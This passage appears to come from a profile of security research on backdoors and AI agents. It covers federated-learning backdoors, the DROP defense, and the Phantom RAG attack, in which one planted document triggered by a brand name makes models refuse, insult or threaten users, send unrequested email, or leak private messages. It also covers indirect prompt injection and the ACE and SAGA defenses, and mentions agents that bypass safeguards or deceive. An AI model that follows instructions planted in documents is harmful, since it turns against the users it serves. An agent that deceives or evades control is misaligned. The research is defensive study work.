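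In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could use that position to plant a backdoor, which makes a system misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. Nita-Rotaru's website dates the journal version to 2024. The system ran over GossipSub, the message-spreading protocol that she also analyzed with formal methods. The attacker had full control of a few computers and, in the strongest version, a complete map of the connections. The researchers compared several ways to choose which computers to compromise, including by number of neighbors and by PageRank, which also accounts for the neighbors' own importance.

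They tested the attack on four sets of images and several network shapes. An attacker who controlled 5% of the computers, or three in a network of 60, could plant a highly successful backdoor without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. The attack could still succeed when the attacker saw only 20% of the network. Connection failures made the attack stronger because updates from honest computers were lost.

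The scale-free network, in which a few hubs have far more connections than the other computers, was the most vulnerable. Syros and colleagues attribute this to the hubs. But their 60-computer scale-free network also had 576 connections, compared with 166 in the random network, so having more routes for malicious updates may explain part of the difference.

Defenses adapted from server-based training had limited success. The researchers' own defense clips a computer's update and its neighbors' updates at different limits, so that the computer's own data counts for more. It stopped the backdoors without reducing accuracy. Relying less on neighbors makes sense when any of them may be malicious, although the purpose of training together is to learn from them.

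### DROP: removing a backdoor at a cost in accuracy

Georgios Syros also led work on a defense for training with a central server. In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) found that existing defenses depended heavily on routine training settings, such as how much the model changes at each step. They identified ten combinations of settings that produced an accurate image classifier but let a backdoor succeed more than 85% of the time. None of the seven existing defenses they tested worked for all ten. In one example of the attack, a small mark in the corner of a picture made the model classify a plane as a horse.

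DROP first sorts the clients' updates into two groups by similarity and treats the smaller group as suspect. This fails when a random selection contains more malicious clients than honest ones, so the server also keeps a penalty score for each client from round to round. In the paper's example, 40 of 100 clients are malicious and 20 are selected per round. The paper's estimate is that malicious clients would be in the majority in about a third of rounds, but an exact calculation gives about 10%.

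Some poisoned updates look too much like honest ones for either step to catch. DROP therefore adds knowledge distillation, in which a new model is trained to imitate existing ones. The server generates artificial images, averages the outputs of the accepted clients' models on them, and trains a clean copy to match those averages. This is meant to preserve what the clients' models have in common and dilute the backdoor. The server needs a small set of clean images to start.

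With 20% of clients malicious, DROP reduced the backdoor's average success rate to 1.93% across the ten settings. It also reduced average ordinary accuracy to about 73%, compared with 86% for the undefended models. Distillation was responsible for both effects. In one setting, DROP without distillation had 87% accuracy and a 91% backdoor success rate, compared with 76% and 1.3% for full DROP. Against less stealthy poisoning in the same setting, the version without distillation was enough, and it ran in about a quarter of the time.

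In the ten tests, every client had a similar mix of images, but clients in real systems usually hold different kinds of data. This makes honest clients' updates differ too, so malicious ones are harder to detect. When Syros and colleagues varied the mix between clients, DROP still kept the backdoor's success rate at or below 16.5% on handwritten characters, but the rate rose to between 81% and 93% on the more complex color photographs used in the ten tests.

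## Attacks on and defenses for systems built on language models

Attackers insert backdoors into federated learning models during training. They can also attack systems built on language models after training, through outside material the model processes, such as documents, web pages and the output of other programs. Since 2024, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea have studied these later attacks and designed systems to limit the damage.

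### Phantom: a backdoor in one document

A language model's knowledge dates from its training, and the model sometimes makes up facts. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses both problems by giving the model documents fetched from a collection to use in its answer. The retriever converts each short passage in the documents into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the user's question. It then selects the k passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. The generator, a language model, receives the question and these passages and writes the answer. If k is 5, an attacker needs only one passage in the top five to have a chance of changing the answer.

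*Phantom* (2024), led by Harsh Chaudhari and Giorgio Severi at Northeastern, planted a backdoor this way with a single document. The trigger is an ordinary word or name, such as a brand, that users type without knowing its effect. Matthew Jagielski, by then at Google DeepMind, was a coauthor.

In the threat model, the attacker gets one document onto the victim's computer, for example by spam email, but does not control the computer or know what other documents it holds. If the RAG system draws on the web, the attacker could post the document on a public site instead. The researchers first assumed that the attacker knew which retriever and generator the system used, which is plausible because many developers reuse public models. They later dropped this assumption.

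The attack has two stages. The first makes the document similar to questions that contain the trigger and dissimilar to other questions, so the retriever selects it only when the trigger appears. The second makes the generator follow an instruction in the document, overcoming the model's safety training if necessary.

An earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, also targeted both the retriever and the generator, but the attacker had to choose each question in advance and plant several passages for it. Phantom needs only one passage to affect all questions that mention the trigger. It suits an attacker who wants to produce a kind of behavior, such as hostility toward a brand, whatever the user asks about it, while PoisonedRAG suits one who wants a particular false answer to a particular question.

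### Success rates and the test on Chat with RTX

The main experiments used MS MARCO, a collection of more than 8 million passages and about a million real user questions. Chaudhari and colleagues also tested the attack on two other datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They tried three retrievers and seven generators, from Google's small Gemma 2B to OpenAI's GPT-4. They used 25 questions for each trigger and averaged the results of three runs. In the tests of refusals and negative opinions, the planted document missed the top five for at most 10.7% of the questions.

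The table gives the share of answers that refused the question or expressed a negative opinion of the trigger, averaged over three triggers for each goal.

| Generator | Refusal, no attack | Refusal, attack | Negative opinion, no attack | Negative opinion, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 51% | 91% | 0% | 86% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21% | 95% | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma 7B | 55% | 77% | 0% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12% | 83% | 0% | 90% |

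The Gemma models declined about half of the questions even without the attack, so their refusal rates overstate its effect. With Gemma 7B and the trigger "Spotify", the attack raised refusals only from 57% to 67%. The negative opinions are clearer evidence because none appeared without the attack.

Harmful output was harder to produce. The attack made Vicuna 7B insult the user in 52% of cases and Llama 3 threaten the user in 28%. In another test, Llama 3 could send email, and the attack made it send email the user hadn't requested 64% of the time. Documents Chaudhari and colleagues prepared for other models also had some success against GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

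The team then attacked Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA application that runs RAG on a user's computer. They did not know how its retriever worked, so they prepared the document using a public retriever. With NVIDIA's default collection of gaming articles, a question about the Xbox produced a hostile answer. With a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, the word "credit" made the application print the retrieved passages, including private messages. These demonstrations showed that the attack could work on a commercial product, but did not measure how often it succeeded. The team reported the attack to NVIDIA.

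All the named generators date from 2023 or 2024, and far more capable models have since replaced them, so the percentages do not predict how often the attack would succeed today. But the underlying problem also affected later products. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that became public in June 2025. A malicious email could extract sensitive data from the material Copilot was working with, without any action by the user.

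Chaudhari and colleagues discuss several defenses. Filters for unnatural text may stop simple attacks, but a determined attacker can evade them. Checking where documents come from would help, although someone would have to certify the sources, and a more restricted collection would contain less information. In the defense with the strongest guarantee, the generator answers separately from each retrieved passage, and the system then combines the answers. One poisoned passage out of five then affects only one of the five answers, which should help against Phantom. An attacker who plants several passages, as in PoisonedRAG, could still corrupt a majority of the answers. The method also requires more computation and probably makes the answers less useful.

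In many of the Phantom tests, the second stage needed only a plain instruction in a document, which the generators followed without any special text to overcome their training. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system reads while doing its task.

In her talk *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Nita-Rotaru (2025) divided the defenses into two groups. Model-level defenses train the language model to resist malicious instructions. She called them a first line of defense, but said that they are expensive to train and that strong attackers can evade them. System-level defenses restrict what the software around the model can do, so they work with any model, though they may slow the system down. Either kind may make a system less useful. She argued that systems need both kinds and that few researchers had worked on system-level defenses. She and Oprea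 have designed two of these, ACE and SAGA.

### ACE: planning before reading

Many systems let a language model call apps, which are outside programs that read files, send email or book taxis. Usually the model receives the result of each call before generating the next step, so text from one app can change every later step.

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) showed that an existing defense, IsolateGPT, did not stop a malicious app from interfering with another app. IsolateGPT runs each app in isolation, but a central language model still reads the apps' descriptions and outputs. In the tests, a user wanted to know a taxi fare and had two fare apps, one of them malicious. The malicious app's output could end the task before the other app ran, or make the system report an inflated fare for the other app. Its description could also make the system leave the other app out of the plan.

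ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute. If a user asks it to email a file to a colleague, it works as follows:

1. A language model reads only the user's request. It invents the generic apps the task needs, here a file reader and an email sender, and writes a short program that uses them. It does not know which apps the user has installed, so none of them can influence the program.
2. ACE looks for installed apps that can play each generic role. It judges each candidate separately, which prevents one app's description from ruling out another app.
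3. ACE checks where the program would send data. Apps and data carry security labels, and ACE rejects a plan that would pass data to an app without clearance for it. For example, bank details with the label "financial" cannot go to an email app with clearance only for "personal" data.
4. ACE runs the program with each app in its own restricted environment. Apps cannot contact each other directly, and the planning models never read their output.

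When several plans pass the check, ACE chooses the one that needs the fewest privileges. For example, it chooses a plan that needs network and file access over one that also needs control of the operating system. If each plan needs a privilege that the other does not, ACE picks one at random.

The team tested ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which the output of one app contains an instruction to call another, harmful app. ACE never called the harmful app with any of the language models tested. This result is largely due to its design, because its planner never reads an app's output and so cannot follow instructions in it. ACE also stopped all three attacks that had worked on IsolateGPT.

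ACE's protections made it less useful. With the best combination of models, it chose the right apps in 82.1% of cases and ran them without error in 91.7% of those, so it completed 75.2% of the tasks overall. When one model did all the planning, it completed between 47.2% and 67.8%. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2026) added more tests when they published *ACE* at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026. In these tests, the system blocked every attack in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, and completed more than 80% of a set of tool-use tasks from LangChain, which makes software for building such systems.

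ACE treats the user's request, its own planning software and the barriers around the apps as trusted. It relies on the user to label sensitive data correctly and cannot detect leaks of mislabeled data. The threat model excludes apps that break out of their restricted environments or learn secrets indirectly, for instance from how the computer behaves while they run. A malicious app can still give a false answer to its own part of the task. For example, ACE stops a taxi app from changing a competitor's fare but does not check whether the app's own fare is true. Because ACE plans everything in advance, it is less suitable for tasks where the model has to read a result before deciding what to do.

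Northeastern University's *Security of LLM Agents* project page lists Evan Li as an undergraduate and Tushin Mallick and Evan Rose as doctoral students. The three shared lead authorship of ACE equally. William Robertson, also at Northeastern, was another coauthor.

Robertson and Rose also worked with Nita-Rotaru and researchers at Mozilla on *MUZZLE* (2026), a tool that automatically tests web-browsing AI agents for vulnerability to indirect prompt injection. It monitors what an agent does, chooses where to hide instructions and revises attacks that fail. It found 44 new attacks across four web applications and ten attacker goals. Three of the attacks started in one application and affected another.

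### SAGA: deciding which agents may make contact

An AI agent uses a language model to choose and carry out actions with software tools. Agents also increasingly deal with each other. Alice's calendar agent might contact Bob's to arrange a meeting, for example, and Bob needs a way to control which agents can reach his. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, designed a system for this around a central service called the Provider. It works as follows:

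1. Bob registers with the Provider, which uses an outside identity service to confirm that he is a real person. Agents cannot register themselves or other agents.
2. Bob registers his agent. He signs its details, uploads a batch of one-time keys and sets a contact policy, which lists the agents that may make contact and how many keys each may receive.
3. Alice's agent asks the Provider for access. If the policy allows it and she has keys left, the Provider sends her agent the address of Bob's agent and one key.
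4. The two agents connect directly and use the key to agree on a shared secret through Diffie-Hellman exchange, the technique that Secure Spread extended to groups. Bob's agent then issues an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
5. Alice's agent attaches the token to every request, and Bob's agent checks it. When the token runs out, Alice's agent has to go back to the Provider for another key.

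When more than one rule in a policy matches an agent, the most specific one applies. Suppose Bob allows 25 keys to any agent from Alice's company but 15 to Alice's calendar agent. Her calendar agent gets 15, and if each key yields one token that covers 10 requests, it can make 150 requests before Bob has to renew its allowance. Bob can also block her agent from getting new keys at any time, or deactivate his own agent.

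The number of requests per token involves a trade-off between speed and security. Syros and colleagues estimate the added delay as

delay for m requests = (r + c) × ⌈m/Q⌉,

where r is the time for a message to reach the Provider and return, c is the time for the cryptography (about 7 milliseconds), Q is the number of requests per token, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If r is 100 milliseconds, 100 requests take an extra 10.7 seconds with a new token each time but only 1.07 seconds with 10 requests per token. A larger Q also gives a compromised agent more requests before it has to return to the Provider.

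The researchers tested SAGA with agents that scheduled meetings, prepared expense reports and wrote a blog post together. The agents completed every task, and SAGA added 0.165 seconds, less than 0.6% of the total time. The team also programmed eight kinds of malicious agent. SAGA rejected seven, including agents that used a stolen token or impersonated another agent. The eighth had a valid token, so SAGA could only limit how long it stayed in contact.

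Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) presented an extended version of *SAGA* at NDSS. It added formal proofs of the secrecy of communication between agents and the authentication of both registration and communication. Coauthor Jacob Ginesin had earlier worked with Nita-Rotaru on the formal analysis of SCTP. The team also split the Provider's records across several groups of machines and measured a capacity of about 270 million agents with seven groups.

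SAGA does not defend against prompt injection, which its designers list as outside their goals. It also does not control what an agent's own code does. If an attacker takes over an agent that Bob has approved, SAGA limits that agent's contact with Bob's agent but does not examine its messages. The design assumes that the identity checks work and, above all, that the Provider follows the rules.

### When the Provider is malicious

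Nita-Rotaru and Oprea examined that last assumption with Matthew Laws. The 2026 version of SAGA keeps several copies of the Provider's data, which protects only against crashes. Laws and colleagues considered Byzantine failures, in which an attacker controls some of the copies. In their attacks, a compromised Provider could register users without checking their identity, leak private data, let unauthorized agents make contact, or block authorized ones.

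The safest remedy, SAGA-BFT, requires enough copies to agree on each operation, as Steward did for distant servers. For the most common requests, it handled only about 1% as many as SAGA. Two faster versions check for signs of misconduct. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95% of SAGA's speed, and having a few agents send test requests kept about 85%. These methods can miss some attacks and may detect others too late, since replacing a compromised Provider does not recover stolen passwords.

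Laws and colleagues therefore also propose a mixed system, in which only the agents with the most power get full Byzantine protection. At best, the mixed system took about twice as long as SAGA to answer a request. Its operator also has to decide in advance which agents are dangerous enough to justify the delay.

### Statements on the risks of AI agents

Nita-Rotaru has also described the risks of AI agents in her teaching and talks. In the description of her spring 2026 graduate course at Northeastern University, *Security of Agentic AI Systems*, she warns that "misaligned or poorly defined objectives" can lead agents to take unsafe shortcuts, bypass safeguards or behave deceptively. She calls the security, reliability and alignment of agents a critical priority as their use spreads. Students in the course study attacks and defenses, and a research project counts for 40% of the grade.

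In her 2025 talk, Nita-Rotaru expressed concern that agents could evolve unpredictably and "operate beyond meaningful human control". She wanted users to be able to oversee their agents from registration to shutdown and to stop rogue ones. She also called for accountability and for limits on how unpredictable agents can be. Northeastern University's project page focuses more on attackers, listing prompt injection, the hijacking of agents, the spread of malware and leaks of personal data. According to the page, companies already use agents in healthcare and finance.

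Unlike the threat models of ACE and SAGA, the course description covers harm caused without an attacker, by an agent with a badly chosen objective. Under SAGA, the agent's owner could deactivate it and other users could block it, but only after someone noticed the problem.
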